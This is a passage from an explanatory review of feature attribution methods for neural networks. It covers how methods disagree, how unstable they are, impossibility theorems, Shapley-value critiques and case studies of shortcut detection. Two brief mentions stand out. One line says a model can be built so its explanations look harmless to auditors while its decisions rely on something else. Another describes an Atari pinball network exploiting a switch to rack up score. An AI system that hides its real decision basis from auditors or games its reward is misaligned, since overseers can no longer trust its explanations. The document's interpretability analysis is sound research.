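The COMPAS results largely follow the division between sensitivity and contribution. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity, consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, which measure contribution. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, so a gradient and integrated gradients are likely to conflict even if both are calculated correctly.

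In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the time and gradient times input 7 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, so it could lead people to reject an accurate explanation of a model that behaves strangely.

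The paper's headline figure is that 86 percent of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. This figure appears to be based on the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work. Half of them had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and 36 percent had no way to decide. The other 14 percent proposed measuring faithfulness.

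### Different neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) offers a mathematical explanation of the disagreement, proving that eight methods all fit a linear model to the original one. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use to compare the two models (the neighbourhood) and in whether they match the models' outputs or their slopes.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model matches |
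|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random changes to the features | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random changes | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled by a number just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by a number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Outputs |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Random subsets of features, weighted differently | Outputs |

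The eighth method, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that adds random noise to the features instead of switching them off.

A linear model has one slope per feature, so its best match for varying slopes is their average. In the x₁²x₂ example, scaling the input by α gives slopes of 2α² and α². Averaging these over α from 0 to 1 gives the integrated gradients, 2/3 and 1/3. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation σ gives averages of 2 and 1 + σ². When σ is 1, the two features tie at 2, although the plain gradient ranks x₁ first.

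Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. A linear explanation of a nonlinear model may fit well in one neighbourhood, but there is always another where it fits badly. In the example, the gradient gives the linear model 1 + 2(x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1). It predicts 1.2 at (1.1, 1), close to the true output of 1.21, but −2 at (0, 0), where the true output is 0. The Shapley values give 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is exact at (0, 0) but predicts only 1.05 at (1.1, 1).

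To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose a test: an explanation of a linear model should return the model's own weights. For data with continuous values, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five methods fail because they return each weight multiplied by its feature's value. But the test is defined in a way that favours methods that measure sensitivity. For 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 10), it accepts (3, 1) and rejects (3, 10), although only (3, 10) shows how much each feature contributed to the output of 13.

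Their experiments are more useful for choosing a method. They trained neural networks on health and economic data from the World Health Organization and on credit applications, then altered the features that each method ranked highest or lowest. The methods that measure contributions did best when features were set to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added. The best-scoring method can thus depend on the alteration a benchmark uses, so the alteration should resemble the change the user cares about.

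This account doesn't justify every disagreement, because it leaves out Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation, among others. For example, guided backpropagation may disagree with the gradient because its modified backward rule has lost information about the class.

### Averaging methods and training for agreement

Some researchers have combined the scores of several methods into one. Averaging the five rows for x₁²x₂ gives about (0.99, 0.73). These numbers don't predict the effect of a small change or of removing a feature, and they add up to 1.72 although the output rose by only 1. Including SmoothGrad would change the average. Averaging makes sense for noisy estimates of the same quantity, such as repeated runs of LIME, but these methods estimate different quantities.

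*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) instead trains the model to make two attribution methods, gradients and integrated gradients, agree more. The training loss penalizes both wrong predictions and low correlation between the two attributions. A setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight agreement gets.

They tested this on small networks and three datasets with six or seven features each. On California housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87 to 96 percent. Agreement also improved for methods not used in the training. Between SmoothGrad and LIME, for instance, it rose from 56 to 79 percent. On electricity data, training for agreement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and the networks still outperformed a linear model on all three datasets.

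Training networks for agreement could make the methods agree by making them all equally uninformative. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of them in its top five for 11.8 percent of predictions from ordinary networks and 9.1 percent from networks trained for agreement. Random scores would have put one there more than 98 percent of the time. This rules out scores that are no better than random, but it doesn't test whether the scores of the useful features are right.

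The training also made the networks more nearly linear. A standard penalty on large weights made the networks about as linear but barely improved agreement, so linearity alone wasn't enough. The function 3x₁ + x₂ suggests why, because it is linear but its sensitivities and contributions rank the features in opposite orders at (1, 10).

Training a model to make attribution methods agree produces a different model, so it can't resolve their disagreement about one already in use. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test whether the new explanations help people make better decisions.

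### Retraining the same model

Attributions can also change when the method stays the same. In the earlier example, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the model f = x₁ has marginal Shapley values of (1, 0) at (1, 1). The model g = x₂ makes the same predictions on all real data, but its values are (0, 1). Each set of scores is faithful to its own model, but the data give no reason to prefer either model. When features are strongly correlated rather than identical, random choices during training can determine which one a model relies on more.

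Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) turn this into a theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Suppose two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Any ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them or leave the pair tied, so rankings that are faithful to each model must differ. The result follows almost directly from its definitions, so its importance depends on how often equally good models disagree in this way.

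Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, using XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. For each model, they ranked features by the average size of their SHAP values over up to 500 examples. They called a dataset unstable if at least 3 of the 20 rankings (more than 10 percent) reversed the majority's order for any one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. By this standard, 52 datasets (68 percent) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 features.

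The survey would count a dataset as unstable even if only its 30th and 31st features swapped places, so it did not measure how often the top feature changes. The preprint's introduction nevertheless claims that the "most important feature" changes in 68 percent of the datasets. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could swap, which may explain part of their higher rate of instability.

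Caraker and colleagues call 68 percent a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a borderline pair. Their paper puts the chance of detecting one at 60 percent in some places and 32 percent in others. The lower figure is correct for a pair that swaps in exactly 10 percent of models. But the true rate could also be lower than 68 percent, because a pair that swaps in only 5 percent of models has a 7.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold by luck. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they varied independently, at least one would cross it about 90 percent of the time.

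Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In a set of real loan records, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age mattered much more to the models. The preprint's example of a lender whose top factor alternates between income and debt-to-income ratio "roughly half the time" is exaggerated. In the preprint's simulation, those two features had a correlation of 0.99 and swapped in 8 percent of models. Features swap in about half of models only when they are almost equally important, like two measures of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset, which swapped in 48 percent.

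Retraining also needs some source of randomness to change the feature rankings. When Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost on all the rows and columns every time, 50 different random seeds produced identical rankings. When they trained each model on a random sample of rows, the rankings became unstable again, so a lender that retrains on new data could still see its rankings change.

The survey concerns overall rankings, whereas a simulation by Caraker and colleagues looked at individual loan decisions. They generated 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models on them. For 43.2 percent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which model was used to explain the decision. They deliberately included features that could nearly replace one another, so the figure can't be applied to real lenders.

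Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging each feature's scores over at least 25 models. Unlike averaging across methods, this combines scores that measure the same quantity, and it gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores. They claim that it reduces swaps in feature rank to below 1 percent, but one pair of monthly bill amounts in a Taiwanese credit dataset still swapped 16 percent of the time. The average also describes the training procedure rather than any one model. For two models f = x₁ and g = x₂, it gives (0.5, 0.5), which is wrong for both. A lender that must report which factors its deployed model scored needs that model's own attributions.

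The preprint also misreports earlier work. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on what someone can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. The preprint credits them with proving that the two properties cannot coexist, which is false because the Shapley value satisfies both.

### Small changes to the input

A change to the input can change the attributions without changing the prediction. Kindermans and others showed this by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the network to cancel it out. In the earlier example of 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 10), if x₁ is recorded on a scale that reads 5 units higher, the input becomes (6, 10) and the equivalent model is 3x₁ + x₂ − 15. The output is still 13 and the gradient is still (3, 1), but gradient times input changes from (3, 10) to (18, 10), so x₁ now ranks above x₂.

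Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) changes in the same way. If the baseline moves with the scale, to (5, 0), the scores stay at (3, 10). The mistake in this case is treating 0 as "absent" after its meaning has changed.

Attributions can also change sharply when the scale stays the same and the input changes only slightly. Ghorbani and others showed in 2019 that this is common in neural networks. The usual demonstration is an input close to the original that has the same predicted class but very different attributions. Dombrowski and others, also in 2019, traced the problem to curvature, which is how quickly the model's slopes change from one point to the next.

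For example, x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(100(x₁ − x₂)) has the same kind of small ripple as the function used earlier to explain noisy gradient maps:

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0.99, 1.01) |
| (1.031, 1) | 2.031 | (0, 2) | (1.04, 0.99) | (1.03, 0.99) |

The gradient reverses completely, while occlusion barely changes. Integrated gradients is also fragile here because the slopes are (2, 0) all along its straight path from the baseline, (0, 0), to (1, 1).

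The gradient is nevertheless correct at both points, because the model's slope itself changes between them. Raising x₁ by 0.001 increases the output by about 0.002 at (1, 1) and by almost nothing at (1.031, 1). SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 again recovers the broad trend, giving an average gradient of almost exactly (1, 1) at both points.

Dombrowski and others proposed another form of smoothing, which replaces each ReLU with a rounded version called softplus. When a ReLU's input moves from −0.01 to 0.01, its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Over the same range, the slope of a softplus with a sharpness setting of 10 rises only from 0.475 to 0.525. This makes the attributions steadier, but if the deployed network keeps its ReLUs, the attributions describe a slightly different model.

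Fragility can be deliberate, because a developer can build a model whose explanations look harmless to auditors but whose decisions are based on something else.

### Is the explanation or the model unstable?

Many robustness measures compare an input's attributions with those of nearby inputs and count any difference as a flaw in the method. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that a model may treat two inputs differently even when they look alike to a person. When they added noise of at most 0.05 to each value in one image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. If the prediction changes, a faithful explanation should probably change too.

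Their own measure compares attributions only between inputs with similar logits for the same predicted class. They train a separate image generator for each input to produce such variants, then average the distance between the original's attributions and those of the variants.

To test the new measure, Kiourti and colleagues trained one good and one poor network on each of three image collections. For handwritten digits, the good network was 99.1 percent accurate and the poor one 69.0 percent. An older measure, which compares each image with nearby training images, ranked the methods differently for the good and poor networks. On small colour photographs, it ranked integrated gradients last for the good network and fourth for the poor one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order each time, which Kiourti and colleagues take as evidence that it tests the method rather than the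 model.

A constant order is weaker evidence than that. The measure uses the raw distance between two sets of scores, so dividing all of a method's scores by ten would make the method look ten times as robust. A method that gave every image the same map would get a perfect result. The example images also allowed logits to differ by up to 5, which can change the odds between two classes by a factor of about 148. Even when outputs are nearly the same, the reasons for them can differ, as the gradient example shows.

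Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was among the most robust methods but scored lowest on faithfulness, while integrated gradients and gradient times input were less robust but scored higher on faithfulness. They ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness. Part of the apparent trade-off may come from their faithfulness test. Like Sensitivity-N, it compares attribution scores with the effect of removing groups of pixels, so it tests how well the scores capture contributions, whereas SmoothGrad measures sensitivity.

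## What can an attribution prove about a model's behaviour?

Bilodeau and colleagues (preprint 2022, published 2024) prove that, for some of the most popular attribution methods, a positive score for a feature such as income does not imply that earning more would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that income makes no difference. They consider only whether the output rises, falls or stays flat when one feature moves a short distance from its current value and the others stay fixed.

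### One score, several behaviours

A model with a single feature is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | As x increases near 1, the output | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | rises | 1 |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | falls | 1 |
| 2x up to 0.5, then always 1 | 0 | 1 | stays flat | 1 |
| 9x − 4 up to 0.5, then x | −4 | 1 | rises | 5 |

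With one feature, completeness determines the attribution, because the feature's score must equal the difference between the two outputs. The first three models therefore get the same score, although they behave differently at the input. The first and fourth models are identical from 0.5 upwards but get different scores.

To extend this to many features, Bilodeau and colleagues use a second property, linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, linearity requires each feature's score to equal the score its function would get alone. Any model in the table can therefore become one term of a larger sum and keep its score. Integrated gradients and the marginal version of SHAP are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one.

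### The theorem

The theorem treats reading an attribution as a statistical test. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Specificity is the probability that the user answers "rises" when the output does rise. Sensitivity, which here has its statistical meaning and has nothing to do with slopes, is the probability that the user answers "falls" when it does fall. Both rates refer to the worst model in the class, so a rule that fails on one model gets no credit for succeeding on the others. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for interpreting its scores,

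specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so it already reaches this limit.

The proof generalizes the table. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, a sufficiently rich class of models contains one with both. It therefore contains a rising model and a falling model with the same score, which the user has to treat alike. If the user answers "falls" 30 percent of the time on seeing that score, sensitivity is at most 0.3 and specificity at most 0.7.

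The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. This is easy to satisfy, since one example outside the neighbourhood is enough when the baseline is the training data. The second is that the model class can match any behaviour of interest near the input and continue piecewise linearly elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can do this, but linear models can't.

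The theorem applies to two common uses of attribution. In recourse, an applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature. In detecting spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, a developer wants to know whether the output changes at all when the feature does. Bilodeau and colleagues also criticize a study of cancer trials by Liu and others, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover that case, because it assumes continuous features, whereas a criterion is either applied or removed. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion can raise the hazard ratio when combined with some criteria and lower it when combined with others, so that its average effect is near zero.

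Much like Caraker and colleagues, Sarpong and Commey misreport the result as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues formally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so switching to another method that satisfies them may not help a user much.

### What extra assumptions can restore

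The theorem's limit applies to the worst-case model, so it doesn't give an error rate for a typical one. The obvious rule is to answer "rises" whenever the score is positive. At least one rising model has a negative score and at least one falling model has a positive score, so the rule's sensitivity and specificity are both 0 by the theorem's measure. That makes the rule look worse than a coin flip, although it may be right for most models in use.

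Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study an average case. For the models ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the slope at an input of 1 is 2a − 1. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the attribution is 0.25a − 1. The slope and attribution have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31 percent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate for a family of models like this at 25 percent or more, but their proof requires the baseline values to average 0, a condition missing from their statement of the result. With a single baseline of 0.8, which meets the stated conditions, the signs differ only about 2 percent of the time.

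The error is small in that case because the baseline is close to the input, so the model's slope has little room to change between them. A limit on how quickly the slope can change can make an attribution conclusive. Suppose a one-feature model gets an attribution of 1 over a distance of 1, so its average slope is 1. If its slope can't change by more than 0.5 per unit of distance, the slope at the input must lie between 0.75 and 1.25, and the output must be rising there. A limit on steepness alone isn't enough, since the falling model in the table is never steeper than 3.

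The plain gradient needs no baseline, and by definition it describes how the output responds to small enough changes in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues make the stronger claim that one neighbourhood size works for a whole class of models, but in their proof they choose the size after fixing the model. For any fixed size, a model could be flat at the input and rise steeply just beyond it, so the stronger claim would also need a limit on how sharply the models can curve.

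### Tests on eight datasets

Training might produce models that are better behaved than the theorem's worst cases. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, three of images and five of tabular data, including credit approvals and the ages of shellfish. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attribution predicted which direction gave the higher average output, and whether the features with the largest attributions were the ones that changed the output most.

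SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The test for direction put methods that measure contributions at a disadvantage, because it took a high score to mean that raising the feature raises the output. For the model 3x with a baseline of 0, an input of −1 has a score of −3, yet raising x raises the output. A user who knew that the input was below the baseline could correct for this sign reversal. The reversal may also explain why integrated gradients usually did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, since no input is below the minimum. The theorem covers every rule for interpreting the scores, including corrected ones, but the experiments probably understate what a careful reader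 could learn from them.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. Testing a specific change takes very little compute. For example, one extra run shows whether the model would approve a loan if the applicant had $1,000 less debt.

Ruling out any change within a range takes more runs, and also a limit on the model's steepness. If the output can't change faster than L, the features can each move by up to δ, and the user wants to detect a change of size ε, the formula for the chance that n random queries find it is

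1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))^p)ⁿ

where p is the number of features that move together. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, a single feature takes 5 runs for a 90 percent chance. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000.

That estimate is too low for the worst case. The formula counts a cube of inputs around the point where the output changes most, and assumes that the whole cube lies inside the tested range. If the point is in a corner, only 1/1,024 of a ten-dimensional cube lies inside the range, and the same guarantee requires about 22 million runs. For one feature, the number rises only from 5 to 11. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, however the queries are chosen, unless the user knows more about the model. Direct querying is therefore practical for one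 feature or a few chosen edits, but not for searching every combination.

### Completeness against local dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret proved a related result in 2019, in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, so they ask that the attributions stay the same as long as the input stays in one region, a property they call weak dependence. They prove that a saliency map can't in general satisfy both weak dependence and completeness, because it has too few scores to describe the linear function in each region. For example, a linear function of two features has two weights and a constant, and two scores can't record all three numbers.

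Their example is a model that computes x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), three inputs from the second region give:

| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

The ranking from integrated gradients reverses even though the model's formula is the same at all three inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counterintuitive, but the reversal is correct as an account of the rise from the baseline, because the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies mostly in the first region, where x₂ has the larger weight.

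They score the network's biases as well as its features. In a ReLU network, multiplying every feature and every bias by its own gradient gives scores that sum exactly to the output. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the first constant gets 1, while the second constant and x both get 0. This satisfies both properties, but it still attributes none of the output to x. For images, the method takes absolute values and rescales each layer's map before adding the maps together, so the final map no longer sums to the output.

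### Shapley scores and logical relevance

Another line of work compares Shapley values with a logical definition of a reason. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. No feature can be dropped from such a set without losing the guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets and irrelevant otherwise.

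*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example of a decision tree with four features. The tree outputs 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the last three zeros guarantee an output of 0 whatever the first feature is, so the first feature is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is nevertheless 0.172, while each of the three relevant features gets −0.120.

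The score arises because Shapley values also cover cases where the other features are unknown. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/16. Learning that the first feature is 0 doubles the average to 3/8, because the output can be 1 only when that feature is 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7 percent of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. Across all the functions, this happened for about 10 percent of inputs, and an irrelevant feature ranked first for fewer than 0.2 percent. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* extends the proof to functions with any number of yes-or-no features.

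The problem also occurs in decision trees that other researchers had published. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, found it for 19.7 percent of the inputs to a medical diagnosis tree and 16.8 percent of the inputs to a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. These figures weight every possible combination of values equally, including some that few patients would have, so the rate among real patients could be higher or lower.

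Huang and Marques-Silva answer several objections, including some raised against their earlier papers. One is that their examples are artificial. They reply that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory, and point to the published trees. They also report that other definitions of the Shapley value, such as those that use a baseline, did even worse in their initial experiments. The most serious objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. They respond that the smallest edit that flips a prediction never needs to change an irrelevant feature, so ranking such a feature first will mislead people whatever the score is supposed to mean.

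Huang and Marques-Silva's examples refute the idea that a larger Shapley value always marks a feature that matters more to the prediction. The examples don't show that Shapley values break their own axioms, though Huang and Marques-Silva suggest this when they quote the promise that a feature with no influence gets a score of 0. That promise, the dummy axiom, doesn't apply to the first feature in the four-feature tree, because that feature affects the output when exactly one of the others is 1. They propose an alternative score that is zero for every irrelevant feature, but computing it means listing all the sets of features that guarantee the prediction, which they acknowledge will be difficult for complex models.

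## Have attribution methods found real shortcuts and bugs?

Researchers have used attribution maps to find shortcuts in real models, including one that had gone unnoticed for years. In the most convincing cases, they used the map only to decide where to look, then edited images and ran the model again to confirm the shortcut. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query.

### Wolves in the snow

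In the best-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf, and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students answered the same questions before and after they saw LIME's explanations:

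| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped, but almost half of the students had thought of snow before seeing them, and both mistakes pointed to it. All 27 students saw the explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking at the pictures again.

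### A tag on the horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 everyday photographs. The classifier's accuracy was excellent, but in some horse pictures most of the relevance lay in the bottom left corner, on a small tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

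The pictures in the PASCAL VOC competition came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a copyright watermark. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the competition's organizers and participants overlooked these watermarks for many years. Researchers call a model that relies on such a shortcut a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that people around 1900 believed could count. Test accuracy doesn't expose these models, because the test images contain the same shortcut as the training images.

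Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably reduced the model's evidence for "horse" but hardly changed the output of a deep network trained on the same collection. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the model's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are convincing evidence even if the relevance scores were inaccurate.

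Most horse pictures had no tag, so the model must have had other ways to recognize them. To find these, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a map for every horse picture and used a clustering algorithm to group similar maps, a method they call spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It produced four groups. The model relied on a horse and rider in one, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on a tag in the remaining two, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

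The same analysis exposed a shortcut in the deep network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the borders. In aeroplane pictures the padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues had already looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. This is probably the best evidence that attribution can uncover a shortcut nobody had suspected, although a person still had to work out what the maps in the group had in common.

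Relevance maps also drew attention to odd behaviour in a network that played the video game Atari Pinball. After long training, its maps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they saw that the network nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch indefinitely. The software allowed this, but a real pinball machine would probably have stopped the game.

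### Markers on chest X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had reason to suspect a shortcut before they computed any maps. Many published COVID-19 detectors were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources would reveal the label. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on data split the same way, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. The networks' predictive performance fell by half on X-rays from other hospitals.

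The saliency maps helped identify the differences that the networks used. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that show which side is left or right. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

To check this, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the shoulder area up to the top border of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two sources had been positioned differently.

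They also trained one network to turn negative X-rays into realistic positive ones and another to do the reverse. These networks changed the markers and borders as well as the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues expect this technique to reveal a wider range of differences than saliency maps do, because the training rewards the networks for finding every feature that separates the two sources.

Testing on data from new hospitals was enough to reveal a problem here, but it won't always be. Some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, also worked in the outside data, so a model that relies on them can pass an external test. This is a good reason to inspect the model as well as measure its accuracy.

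Other shortcuts, such as sharpness, are properties of the whole image, so they have no location for a map to highlight. LIME's superpixels can't express a sepia tone for the same reason. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one particular shortcut. If such a network can separate the positive and negative images in a collection, the shortcut is present. In COVIDx, an early public collection of chest X-rays, differences in sharpness and contrast separated the two classes, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither shortcut.

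*Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* describes a similar case in chemistry. Neural networks predicted how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein, and they seemed to have learned how the two interact. Control calculations and explanation methods later showed that the networks had largely memorized the drug molecules. Similar molecules often bind to related proteins with similar strength, so memorization alone gave reasonable predictions.

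### Planted features

Case histories can't show how often attribution methods miss shortcuts, because undiscovered shortcuts go unreported. Controlled tests avoid this problem by planting a shortcut, so researchers know it is there.

In 2020, Adebayo and others trained a network to tell dogs from birds in pictures whose backgrounds matched the labels perfectly. The network did well on the backgrounds alone, so they treated the background as the correct answer for every attribution map, and found that some methods could detect the network's reliance on it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it did well on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on both together, so a correct map could also include the animal.

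To avoid this ambiguity, Zhou and colleagues made the original pictures useless for predicting the label. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and replaced each label with the result of a coin toss. They then altered only the pictures with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. A network can beat a coin toss on new pictures only by using the presence or absence of the alteration.

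Researchers trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of alteration, which were a watermark, blur, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue. About 70 percent of the networks were more than 95 percent accurate, and for those networks nearly all of the attribution should have been inside the altered region. None of the five methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 percent of its total score inside regions that covered 40 percent of the image, compared with 40 percent for a random map.

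A low percentage on this measure doesn't always mean that a viewer would miss the shortcut, because small scores across the rest of a noisy map can add up to most of the total. Suppose a watermark covers 5 percent of an image, and its pixels have an average score of 10 while all the others have an average of 1. The watermark would stand out in a heatmap but hold only 34 percent of the total score.

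Other results are harder to excuse. As the networks learned to rely on the alteration and became more accurate, the share of attribution inside the altered region rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks. In the other cases it rose slightly or erratically. SHAP also worked less well on fainter watermarks, which are the ones people most need help finding. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence, although the networks could use its absence to predict the negative class.

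In another test, Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. A network trained on these reviews was over 97 percent accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. But the articles received only 8.6 percent of its attention weights, which people sometimes read as importance scores. That was barely more than their 7.9 percent share of the words. Over 11 training runs, the articles' share of attention averaged 10.3 percent.

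Rationale models, which select some of the words in a text and base the prediction only on those, did better. They usually selected the right articles. In a harder version of the test, only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label, but the models sometimes also selected articles from the other half, which would lead a reader to conclude wrongly that those words mattered.

In 2021, Bastings and others tested several attribution methods on text shortcuts. How well a method worked depended on the task, the dataset and the type of shortcut, so a method that finds one shortcut may miss another.

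### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In these experiments, the testers knew what the shortcut was. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where the user doesn't know it, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection they marked one class with a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, the tag "MGH" appeared only on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

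They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. They added it to images that lacked it and that the network did not assign to the marked class, and measured the fraction of predictions that switched to that class. This fraction was the network's spurious score. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts.

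Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods with three measures, each of which uses SSIM to compare two maps:

- The known-signal measure compares a spurious network's map for an image that contains the shortcut with an ideal map that marks only the shortcut. A high score means that the method finds it.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network for an image without the shortcut. A high score means that the map is unlikely to alert the user.
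- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network for an image that contains the shortcut. A high score means that the method may cast suspicion on a network that ignores it.

As a rule of thumb, they treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The results for the hand X-rays were:

| Measure | Shortcut | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
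|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
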